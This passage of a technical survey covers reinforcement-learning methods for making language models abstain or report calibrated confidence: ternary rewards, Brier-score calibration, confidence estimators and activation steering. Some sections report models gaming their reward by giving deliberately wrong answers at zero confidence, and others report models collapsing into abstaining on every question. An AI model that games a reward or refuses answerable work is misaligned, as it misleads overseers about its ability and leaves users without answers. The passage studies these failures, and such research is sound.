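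A small group gives a noisy estimate of q. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time, so it should answer when λ = 1. In a group of seven answers and one abstention, wrong answers will still outnumber right ones about 29% of the time, and the abstention will then gain credit. Training has to average out this noise over many questions.

Dividing by the standard deviation also means that the penalty's size matters in GRPO only when a group contains at least one right answer. If the group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, the size cancels out, and the advantages in the table are the same for λ = 0.1 and λ = 10.

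### TruthRL's comparison of binary and ternary rewards

Wei and colleagues, from the University of Virginia and Meta, presented TruthRL at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They trained two open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with up to 50 web pages each. Only some runs included the web pages. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, compared the models' answers with the reference answers.

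They also included baselines that use information about each model's limits. For every training question, they sampled 256 responses from the model and marked the question as beyond its knowledge if none was right. R-Tuning trains the model to imitate an answer key that gives "I don't know" as the answer to those questions. RFT trains the model to imitate its own reasoning, using samples that end in "I don't know" for the questions beyond its knowledge and samples that end in the right answer for the others.

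The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG with the web pages. The abstention rates and the risk are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told to abstain if unsure | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Imitating the reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 49% |
| RFT | 45.1% | 48.8% | 6.1% | 52% |
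| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 41% |
| RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% | 43% |
| RLKF (rewards refusing questions beyond the model's knowledge) | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% | 38% |
| GRPO, binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| GRPO, ternary reward (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

Training with the ternary reward more than halved the model's wrong answers and also made it more accurate. The last two rows are the most informative because they differ only in the reward. The binary reward produced the highest accuracy but almost eliminated abstentions. Switching to the ternary reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and errors by 20.1 points, so it gives a better score at any penalty for wrong answers above about 0.18.

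A binary reward that counted only right answers removed abstention in a model that had abstained on about 8% of questions when told it could. The case against accuracy-based scoring had lacked this evidence. Abstention disappeared early in training. Before training, taking a majority vote over more sampled responses also increased abstentions and reduced errors. After training for accuracy alone, whether by imitation or with the binary reward, the vote produced almost no abstentions however many responses it counted.

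Wei and colleagues also tracked the two kinds of group separately. With the ternary reward, the share of abstentions rose throughout training in groups made up only of abstentions and errors, and fell in groups with at least one right answer. The formula doesn't guarantee the fall, because an abstention can gain credit even in a group with a right answer. For example, a group of one right answer, two wrong ones and an abstention has a mean reward of −0.25, so the abstention gains +0.30. But the right answer gains five times as much, +1.51, which pulls the model towards answering.

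On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the ternary model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%, while the binary model was wrong on nearly all of them. But accuracy improved only with the web pages. Without them, average accuracy over four benchmarks ended slightly below the original model's. Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with withholding doubtful answers at matched coverage and found that TruthRL's advantage comes mostly from answering better.

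Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *KARL*, training the same two models on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. For Llama, the binary reward raised accuracy from 38.7% to 56.3% and cut abstentions from 6.0% to zero. The ternary reward cut wrong answers from 55.3% to 11.5%, but accuracy fell to 34.9%. With the ternary reward, Qwen abstained on 83% of the questions and got only 11.9% right.

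To keep models answering, Gao and colleagues check during training whether the model can answer a question. If any response in the group is right, an abstention gets the same penalty as an error, and if none is right, an abstention earns 1 point. They also give half of the questions a binary reward in an early stage. With these changes, Llama got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong, and Qwen got 26.3% right and 24.2% wrong. At λ = 1, Llama's score rose slightly, from 23.4 points per 100 questions to 26.0, but Qwen's fell from 6.8 to 2.1. Gao and colleagues report an improvement for both because their preferred reliability score penalizes frequent abstention more heavily. Their reward makes a question worth attempting if the model occasionally gets it right, so it amounts to a lower answering threshold than λ = 1.

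### Which parts of TruthRL matter

The 256-sample test turned out to be unnecessary for the reward. Wei and colleagues tried a knowledge-enhanced version in which an abstention earns +1 on questions beyond the model's knowledge and every other response earns −1. This cut the average hallucination rate over the four benchmarks from 47.7% to 38.3% when added to the binary reward, but barely changed it when added to the ternary reward (18.8% against 18.9%).

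They blame the timing of the test, which happens once, before training, while the model's knowledge keeps changing. GRPO's arithmetic may be a further reason. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so on a question that the model never gets right, rewards of +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and −1. The ternary reward therefore already gives abstention all the credit it can get on these questions. With the binary reward, abstentions there had earned no credit, so the addition helped.

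They also varied the reward r for abstaining, keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each value of r is equivalent to a penalty of λ = (1 + r)/(1 − r).

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent λ | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
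| +0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | +3.1 |

Wei and colleagues take the middle row as support for a neutral reward of 0. But their main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, so a model trained with that penalty ought to do best on it. If each wrong answer loses 3 points instead, the model trained with the equivalent reward scores highest.

The quality of the checker mattered more than these adjustments. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judging model with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. This is probably because fixed rules reject correct answers that are phrased unexpectedly, so answering earns less reward on average than abstaining.

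Learning from fresh samples also helped. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers collected beforehand, left the hallucination rate on CRAG at 43.7%. Collecting new pairs after each round lowered the rate to 29.5% by the third round, but it rose again in the fourth.

The method also worked on other model sizes. Wrong answers on CRAG fell from 45.4% to 16.2% for a Qwen model with 3 billion weights and from 27.1% to 18.2% for one with 32 billion. On the school-level word problems of GSM8K, which were not used in training, Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its accuracy rose slightly. It abstained on only 2.7% of them, so training on hard factual questions had not made it abstain often on arithmetic.

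### Raising the penalty

TruthRL fixes the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues, who call their method Reinforced Hesitation, trained a separate model for each of several penalties. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles, two-thirds of them easy, at penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. In each puzzle, five, six or seven people make statements about one another, and the solver must work out which are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. They used Dr.GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the penalty matters in every group that contains an error.

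With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. At penalties (λ) of 1, 2 and 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. A later test that sampled answers from the λ = 1 model gave 77.5% right and 19.5% abstentions, which leaves 3% wrong. Errors were below 1% at λ = 10, and at λ = 20 the model abstained on everything.

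The λ = 10 model went through a similar state during training. Around step 80 it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 that rate had fallen to 10%, while its abstention rate on the hard puzzles stayed above 95%. Mohamadi and colleagues take this recovery as evidence that the model was learning which puzzles to abstain on and had not lost the ability to solve puzzles. The λ = 20 model did not recover.

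They repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on harder problems from the two most difficult levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows averages over 16 attempts at each of 2,538 problems.

| Penalty λ | Answering threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, out of answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
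| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Going from no penalty to λ = 1 lowers accuracy by less than one point and removes nearly half of the errors. Going from λ = 5 to λ = 10 lowers accuracy by 19 points and removes only 2.5 points of errors, so the model gives up more than seven right answers for each mistake it avoids. That is worthwhile only for a user who thinks a mistake is more than seven times as bad as a right answer is good.

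Mohamadi and colleagues then scored every model at every penalty. On the puzzles, the model trained without a penalty did best when errors were not penalized, with 0.84 points per question, but scored −2.36 when the penalty was 20 points per error. At that penalty, the λ = 10 model scored 0.56, while the λ = 20 model scored zero because it never answers. On MATH, the model trained at the penalty used for scoring did best at λ = 0, 1 and 10. At λ = 2 and λ = 5, the model trained at the next lower penalty beat it by about 0.01 points. For penalties above zero, the matching MATH model also beat one trained to state its confidence.

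The researchers chose when to stop training each MATH model based on its score on the same problems used for the reported results, which probably inflates all of the results slightly. This effect is too small to explain the larger differences, such as the fall in errors from 11.4% to 2.75%.

On medical questions, which depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, the model had to abstain more to gain accuracy. When Qwen3-1.7B answered every question in MedMCQA, a set from Indian medical entrance exams, it got about half right. Trained at λ = 1, it answered 54% of the questions and got 59% of those right. At λ = 5 it answered 7% and got 87% of those right, and at λ = 10 it answered almost none. The pattern was similar on MedQA, whose long patient descriptions were not part of the training.

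### When the model isn't good enough for the penalty

How a model responds to a penalty depends heavily on how accurate it was to begin with. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* by training two models with the same rewards on MedMCQA. When the models had to answer, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B got 46.8% of the questions right and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B got 67.5%. The researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, kept the rewards for right and wrong answers at +1 and −1, and varied the reward for abstaining.

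| Reward for abstaining | Answering threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

At a threshold of 50%, Granite's average answer was no longer worth giving, and it abstained on 78% of the questions. At 65%, it abstained on all of them. Qwen's accuracy was just above even the highest threshold, and it kept answering most questions. At the top reward, it answered 10.3% of the questions wrong, compared with 32.5% for the original model and 27.3% for the original model with the fifth option. It was right on 82% of the questions it answered, so it had become selective. However, its accuracy over all questions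 fell by almost 20 points.

The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Granite's collapse and the fall in Qwen's errors are much larger than that, but the difference between 60.6% and 60.0% is too small to be meaningful.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tests the same idea more directly. Qwen2.5-1.5B got 70.1% of a sample of GSM8K problems right when it answered, so answering everything earns zero at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. Below that penalty, the model kept answering. At 1.25 times that penalty, it still answered 94% of the problems, because within 40 steps training raised its accuracy above the 75% needed to break even. At four times that penalty, it needed 90% accuracy to break even but had reached only 77–80%, and it stopped answering between steps 40 and 80. A model can therefore keep answering under a penalty that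 was too high for it at the start, if its accuracy improves fast enough. Once it stops answering, it can hardly recover, which Che and colleagues attribute to vanishing gradients.

The opposite failure is a model that never tries abstaining. GRPO can give credit only to responses that the model writes, so it can't reinforce abstention if abstentions never appear in a group. Jha and colleagues ran into this on MATH, where the questions are open-ended and have no fifth option to pick. Granite abstained on 0.03% of the problems before training and on none afterwards. Gao and colleagues found the same when they used only a binary reward in the first stage of training. Their model had stopped abstaining by the time they added the reward for it, and it never started again.

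Jha and colleagues' remedy was to have Granite imitate some abstentions before reinforcement learning. They replaced a random 30% of the answers in the imitation data with "I don't know". On MATH, Granite then got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. That is about half the errors of the original model, which got 46% right and 54% wrong. But the run without the imitation stage answered everything and got 66% right and 34% wrong. On these figures, a user would prefer the abstaining model only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about four times the reward for a right one. R-Tuning, which instead chose questions that Granite had got wrong, did worse than the random choice, with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong. The researchers think this was because Granite abstained too often after the imitation stage, on about 60% of questions.

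These runs show practical limits on the method. The penalty has to suit the model's current ability, the model has to abstain occasionally before training starts, and the checker has to recognize right answers. The prompts in TruthRL and Reinforced Hesitation explicitly allow "I don't know", which probably helps the model abstain occasionally before training.

### Passing the question on

A user or another program can take an abstention as a sign that the question needs a different approach. Mohamadi and colleagues use this in what they call a cascade. They first give a question to the model trained at λ = 10, and if it abstains, they try the models trained at 5, 2, 1 and 0 in turn, stopping at the first answer. The most cautious models go first because their answers are the most reliable.

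On the puzzles, the cascade got 88.1% right using an average of 2.2 queries per question, compared with about 84% for the model trained without a penalty (λ = 0). On MATH, it got 90.0% right with 1.58 queries. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the λ = 0 model got 91.1% right but needed ten times as many queries.

The full cascade almost never abstains, so it brings many of the errors back. On MATH it got 10.0% wrong, against 11.4% for the λ = 0 model alone. Without the last model, the cascade abstains on 4.6% of the questions and errors fall to 6.9%, but accuracy also falls by 1.4 points.

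A variant that takes less compute asks the same model again after it abstains, since sampling may produce a different line of reasoning. With up to 64 attempts, the λ = 1 model answered 92.5% of the puzzles correctly, up from 77.5%, and its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. It got about 7% wrong, less than half the error rate of the model trained without a penalty. On MATH the gain was smaller, reaching 90.3% correct with up to 16 attempts.

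### One model for several levels of caution

Training a model for each penalty is expensive, so a developer would rather have one that adjusts to a stated penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model on MATH, drawing a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 at random for each problem and stating it in the prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but only by 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. A model trained at a fixed λ of 3.6 did slightly better.

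The five penalties average 3.6. A model that ignores the stated penalty has the same expected reward as if the penalty were always 3.6, so it can earn a decent reward with one moderate level of caution. It could earn more by learning to adjust to the stated penalty, but training produced little of that gain.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, had much more success. They used the partial-credit form of the scoring, in which c is both the credit for an abstention and the threshold for answering. They trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on maths problems at five values of c from 0 to 0.8, and ended each problem with an instruction suited to the value of c. At c = 0, the instruction was to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer. At c = 0.8, which corresponds to λ = 4, it was to be quite careful and avoid guessing.

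On AIME, a hard competition for American high-school students, the careful instruction (c = 0.8) cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Accuracy was at most 20.9% at c = 0, so it was at most 17.8% at c = 0.8. At least a third of the answers given under the careful instruction were therefore wrong, whereas a model with accurate confidence estimates would have answered only when it was more than 80% sure. The tested model had trained on a different set of problems, which may be part of the reason.

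The two studies differ in several ways, so it isn't clear why only one of them worked. Arora and colleagues used words where Mohamadi and colleagues used a number, and an untrained model may already respond to "avoid guessing". They also changed what the training maximizes. Their objective is

(1 − c) × log P(right) + c × log P(not wrong),

where P is the probability for a given problem. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so a model that has stopped getting a problem right still feels a strong pull towards solving it. In their tests, GRPO and a related algorithm with the plain ternary reward could end in a model that always abstained.

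The caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the collection of datasets with questions that call for abstention, the F1 score for abstaining rose from 0.47 at c = 0.2 to 0.68 at c = 0.8. Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B scored 0.59.

### From answers to actions

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) extends the same reward to search agents, which look things up over several steps before they answer. An agent's chance of success varies widely between questions, so the method estimates that chance and gives a higher reward for refusing questions the agent is likely to get wrong. It also lowers the reward for refusing across a whole batch of questions if the agent starts to refuse too often.

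Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, where uncovering a mine ends the game. They gave full credit for clearing the board, partial credit for surviving without clearing it, and nothing for hitting a mine. With no credit for surviving, the model cleared 67.4% of boards and hit a mine on 17.0%. Its mistakes came mostly late in the game, when it had little to lose by taking a risk. With half credit for surviving, it cleared 77.4% and hit a mine on 6.0%, so in this case rewarding caution also made the model better at the task. Arora and colleagues suspect that safe play keeps the board winnable.

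## The case for training a confidence estimate and deciding outside the model

A model trained with one penalty for wrong answers learns one level of caution, and only some attempts to make that caution adjustable have worked. Selective answering avoids this problem by having the model answer every question and estimate the chance that each answer is right. Whoever deploys the model picks a threshold, and software withholds any answer whose estimate falls below it.

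The strongest argument for this arrangement is that one model can serve users with different tolerance for error, because each service sets λ in its own software. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly and reports a confidence of 0.7. A quiz app sets λ = 1, so its threshold is 50% and it shows the answer, for an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. A service for pharmacists using the same model sets λ = 3, so its threshold is 75% and it withholds the answer, whose expected score would be 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

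A model trained with a ternary reward suits either the pharmacist or the quiz app, but not both. If developers train it at λ = 1, it gives the pharmacist the answer with no sign that the answer is only 70% likely to be right. If they train it at λ = 3, it writes "I don't know", and the quiz app gets no answer.

### Why honest reporting earns the most

All this depends on the 0.7 being accurate. Developers can train a model towards accurate probabilities with a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected score is best when the reported probability equals the true one. The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

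Applied to a language model, a right answer with reported confidence c costs (1 − c)² and a wrong one costs c². If the true probability of being right is q, the expected score is

−q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c².

The slope of the expected score as c changes is 2q(1 − c) − 2(1 − q)c, which simplifies to 2(q − c). The score therefore rises until c reaches q and falls after that, so the best report is c = q. With q = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 or 0.9, and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

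Some other formulas fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome instead of its square, the expected loss at q = 0.7 would be 0.7(1 − c) + 0.3c, or 0.7 − 0.4c. This is smallest at c = 1, so the model would learn to claim certainty about any answer that is more likely right than wrong.

The ternary reward trains a model to apply a single cut-off. At λ = 1, answering is the best action both when q is 0.55 and when it is 0.95, so a model can act optimally without distinguishing the two. Under the Brier score, the best confidence to report is different in each case.

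The two rewards are nevertheless closely related, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, show. They imagine a user whose threshold t could lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and who sees an answer only if c is at least t. For each t, they rescale the ternary reward to +1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. (At t = 0.5 this is TruthRL's +1, 0 and −1.) Averaging over all values of t gives

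- 2c − c² for a right answer, which equals 1 − (1 − c)²;
- −c² for a wrong answer.

This is the Brier score plus one point for a correct answer. Training on it prepares a model for every threshold at once, whereas the ternary reward prepares it for only one.

### Training a model to report its confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses this reward in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The MIT team presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

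The reward needs the extra point for a right answer because, with the Brier score alone, a model can avoid any loss by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened when Qwen2.5-3B was trained. On easy problems from the maths collection BigMath, the model got 95.4% right with a reward for correctness alone, 0.03% with the Brier score alone and 95.3% with both.

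The weight on the Brier term also matters. If the weight is k, a model that reports its confidence honestly has an expected reward of q − kq(1 − q). At k = 1 this is q², which is never negative and always rises with q, so the model maximises its reward by giving the best answer it can. At k = 2 it is q(2q − 1), which is negative whenever q is below 0.5. In that range, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a higher reward than an honest attempt. Tan and colleagues tried k = 2 on reading questions with some of the source paragraphs removed. Accuracy fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easy questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hard ones. On a harder set of maths problems it fell to almost zero.

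Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B before any post-training. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs in a third of the questions and both in another third, so that some questions couldn't be answered from the text. They trained another version on 15,000 maths problems, and compared both with models trained on a binary reward.

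Their main measure, calibration error, sorts answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The table also gives AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each cell shows the result for the binary reward first and RLCR second.

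| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Maths | Maths | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Maths | Five other datasets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

RLCR makes a model's stated confidence far more accurate, with almost no loss in the accuracy of its answers. But someone who wants to withhold weak answers mainly needs confidence scores that rank right answers above wrong ones. A model that gets 62% of questions right and reports 0.62 every time has a calibration error of zero, yet no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A score that ranks well but is badly calibrated is still usable, because a deployer can choose the cutoff from labelled examples.

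By that standard RLCR's lead is smaller. On HotpotQA, the binary-trained model's average probability for the words of its own answer ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's reports did, with an AUROC of 0.72. On maths, a second language model trained only to judge answers reached 0.78. RLCR ranked answers best on the unfamiliar datasets, where a deployer is least likely to have labelled examples.

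Its calibration error on those datasets was still 0.21 to 0.25, so a deployer who sets a threshold of 75% can't assume that three in four of the answers shown will be right. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the model sometimes gives high confidence to answers that contradict each other.

The self-analysis also lengthens replies. On HotpotQA, RLCR used 249 tokens per question (a token is a word or part of one), against 92 for the binary-trained model. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis cut this to 113 tokens but raised the calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09. When asked to analyse its doubts, the binary-trained model used 224 tokens and its calibration error stayed at 0.34, so the improvement in calibration came mostly from the reward.

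Wu and colleagues found some evidence that calibration can carry over between subjects. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths, and its calibration error on SimpleQA's obscure facts was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it answered far fewer questions correctly. Che and colleagues recommend training a confidence report for a different reason, to stop models from responding to penalties by refusing everything.

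### Estimating confidence from a model as it stands

Selective answering doesn't require retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues propose training a model for accuracy alone and applying a threshold afterwards, and they compare four estimators that work on an already trained model.

| Estimator | How it works | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer log-probability | Averages the log-probabilities that the model gave to the words of its final answer | Almost nothing, since the model computes them anyway |
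| P(True) | Shows the model its own answer in a new prompt, asks whether it is true, and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" | One short extra query |
| Semantic entropy | Samples ten more responses, groups those whose answers mean the same, and measures how spread out the groups are | Ten more full responses, plus the comparisons between them |
| Probe | Applies a small classifier to the model's activations at the last word of the response | Almost nothing per question, but fitting it takes thousands of answers marked right or wrong |

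Semantic entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of samples in each group. If all ten samples give the same birthday, it is 0. A split of seven and three gives 0.61, and ten different dates give 2.30. A model that makes the same mistake every time also scores 0, so this method detects guesses better than consistent errors.

Zhang and colleagues tested log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy on three models and three sets of factual questions. In each case, they withheld as many answers as TruthRL had abstained on and measured what share of the withheld answers were wrong. The average was 59% for log-probability, 75% for P(True) and 85% for semantic entropy, compared with 84% for TruthRL's own abstentions.

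Withholding answers at random also catches some errors, so these figures need a baseline. Zhang and colleagues' results imply that Qwen2.5-7B answered about 40% of TriviaQA questions wrongly. Of the answers withheld by log-probability, 44% were wrong, so the method that takes the least compute was barely better than withholding at random. Of those withheld by semantic entropy, 87% were wrong. Damani and colleagues offer a likely reason why log-probability works poorly in models that reason before answering. The model has usually settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning, so it gives the final words a probability near 1 whether or not they are right.

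The probe did about as well as semantic entropy with a fraction of the computation at run time. At the coverage of the standard TruthRL model, the average risk was 31.5% with the probe and 31.3% with semantic entropy. However, Zhang and colleagues fitted each probe on questions from the dataset they tested it on. Damani and colleagues' probe, fitted to a binary-trained model's answers, had an AUROC of only 0.55 on HotpotQA and 0.53 on other datasets. A deployer who doesn't know what users will ask may therefore need the extra samples that semantic entropy requires.

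### Confidence thresholds against models trained to abstain

Mohamadi and colleagues provide the main evidence against deciding outside the model. They trained an RLCR-style version of Qwen3.5-4B on the same competition maths problems as their ternary models. For each penalty λ, they withheld its answers when its confidence was below λ/(1 + λ) and compared its score with that of the ternary model trained at that penalty. The last column gives the ternary model's lead in points per 100 questions.

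| λ | Threshold | RLCR coverage | RLCR risk | Ternary coverage | Ternary risk | Ternary lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 11.3% | 100% | 11.4% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 7.8% | 94% | 6.7% | +1.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 87% | 6.7% | 92% | 6.6% | +4.4 |
| 5 | 83% | 87% | 6.7% | 87% | 6.0% | +4.0 |
| 10 | 91% | 45% | 5.7% | 66% | 4.2% | +18.6 |

The ternary models score higher than RLCR at every nonzero penalty, but part of their lead comes from the choice of thresholds. RLCR's results at the 67% and 83% thresholds are almost identical, so the model hardly ever reported a confidence between those values. Moving the threshold from 83% to 91% removed about 41% of all its answers. A deployer could do better by tuning the threshold. At λ = 2, keeping the 50% threshold would raise RLCR's score from about 69 to 72.5 and cut the ternary models' lead to about 1 point. At λ = 10, using the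 83% threshold would raise it from about 17 to 23 and cut the lead to about 12 points.

Tuning probably can't remove the rest of the ternary model's advantage. At λ = 5 the two methods have nearly the same coverage, but the ternary model has lower risk. At λ = 10 it answers many more problems than RLCR and gets a smaller share of them wrong. Raising RLCR's threshold from 83% to 91% almost halved its coverage but lowered its risk by only one point, because the higher threshold discarded about 12 right answers for every wrong one.

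Mohamadi and colleagues point out that with perfectly calibrated confidence and the same underlying answers, both methods would follow the same rule. They suggest that a small model does better when training uses its limited capacity only for deciding whether to answer, rather than for the harder task of estimating a probability. They didn't test this explanation, for instance by repeating the comparison with larger models.

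The comparison is also between one RLCR model and five ternary models, each trained with the penalty used to score it. It covers one small model on one subject, where the model is right 88% of the time, and doesn't include a probe or semantic entropy. The results are good evidence that a user who knows the penalty in advance can gain from training for it, but they don't show that one abstaining model could serve several users better than one model with a threshold.

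### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Wu and colleagues tried to train a single model to follow a threshold stated in the prompt, which would have removed the main advantage of an external threshold. They drew a threshold at random for each question, but the model abstained about as often whatever threshold they stated, so they turned to reported confidence.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The division cancels the size of the penalty in groups that contain only abstentions and errors, or only right and wrong answers. The penalty's size therefore matters only in groups with all three outcomes, which were rare. He and colleagues dropped the division and scaled down the rewards for high thresholds as training went on, so that large penalties didn't outweigh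 everything else. The division can't fully explain Mohamadi and colleagues' weak result with stated penalties, because their algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

With the new method, RLEC, raising the stated target from 10% to 90% raised the abstention rate of a model with 4 billion weights from about 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks. The share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. The shortfall is worst on obscure facts. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, where the model knows about 5% of the answers, the share fell below the stated target by an average of 38 points over ten targets. RLCR with a threshold did no better, at 40 points.

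He and colleagues also compared the two methods over the same ten targets, giving 1 − p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one at target p. With the 4-billion-weight model, RLCR scored 0.235 per question and RLEC scored 0.214. With a larger, 30-billion-weight model, RLEC scored 0.261 and RLCR scored 0.236. At matched coverage, the larger models were about equal. RLEC was slightly ahead when every question counted equally, and RLCR was slightly ahead when every benchmark did.

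RLEC's clearer advantage is finer control. He and colleagues' RLCR model reported confidences only in multiples of 0.1, so moving a threshold from 0.82 to 0.88 changed nothing, while RLEC responded to targets 0.01 apart. Averaging several reports for the same answer would produce values in between, but would take more computation. Damani and colleagues found that this averaging also improves calibration modestly.

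RLEC has to answer the question again whenever the target changes, and when it abstains there is no answer to use instead. If a model reports its confidence with each answer, a deployer can store both and change the threshold later without running the model again.

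## The case for steering a model's activations at inference

In activation steering, a researcher adds a vector to the model's activations while it processes a question, and the model then writes "I don't know" or asks for a missing detail where it would otherwise have guessed. Abstention training instead changes the model's weights, and selective answering discards answers the model has already written.

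The case for steering assumes that a model already computes whether it can answer a question but often fails to act on the result. If so, developers can strengthen that signal instead of teaching the model its limits. A single number sets the strength of the steering, and a deployer can choose a different value for each service or restore the original model by setting it to zero. Steering also takes little extra time or memory. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found that it made LLaVA 1.6, a model with 7 billion weights that answers questions about images, 1% slower and used an extra half a gigabyte of memory.

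### Finding a direction

In Qwen3-4B, the activations for each token at a given layer are a list of 2,560 numbers, or a point in a 2,560-dimensional space. Researchers look for a direction in this space along which the activations for unanswerable questions lie further than those for answerable ones.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, did this for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They gave each model passages of text followed by a question, and in half of the cases the passage didn't contain the answer. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" in those cases. Their method has five steps:

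1. Run the model on both kinds of question and record its activations at one layer and one token.
2. Average the activations over the unanswerable questions, and separately over the answerable ones.
3. Subtract the answerable average from the unanswerable one. The result is a candidate direction, v.
4. Repeat this for every layer and for each of the few tokens between the end of the question and the start of the reply.
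5. Add each candidate to the activations on a fresh set of questions, and keep the one that most raises the odds of a reply starting with "un", the first token of "unanswerable".

The winning layers were always near the middle of the model.

Suppose the activations had only two numbers, averaging (4, 0) on unanswerable questions and (1, 4) on answerable ones. The difference is (3, −4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives a direction of length 1, v = (0.6, −0.8). To score a new question, we multiply its activations by v entry by entry and add the results. The average unanswerable question scores 2.4 and the average answerable one −2.6, so the midpoint is −0.1. A question with activations (2, 3) scores 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2, which is on the answerable side.

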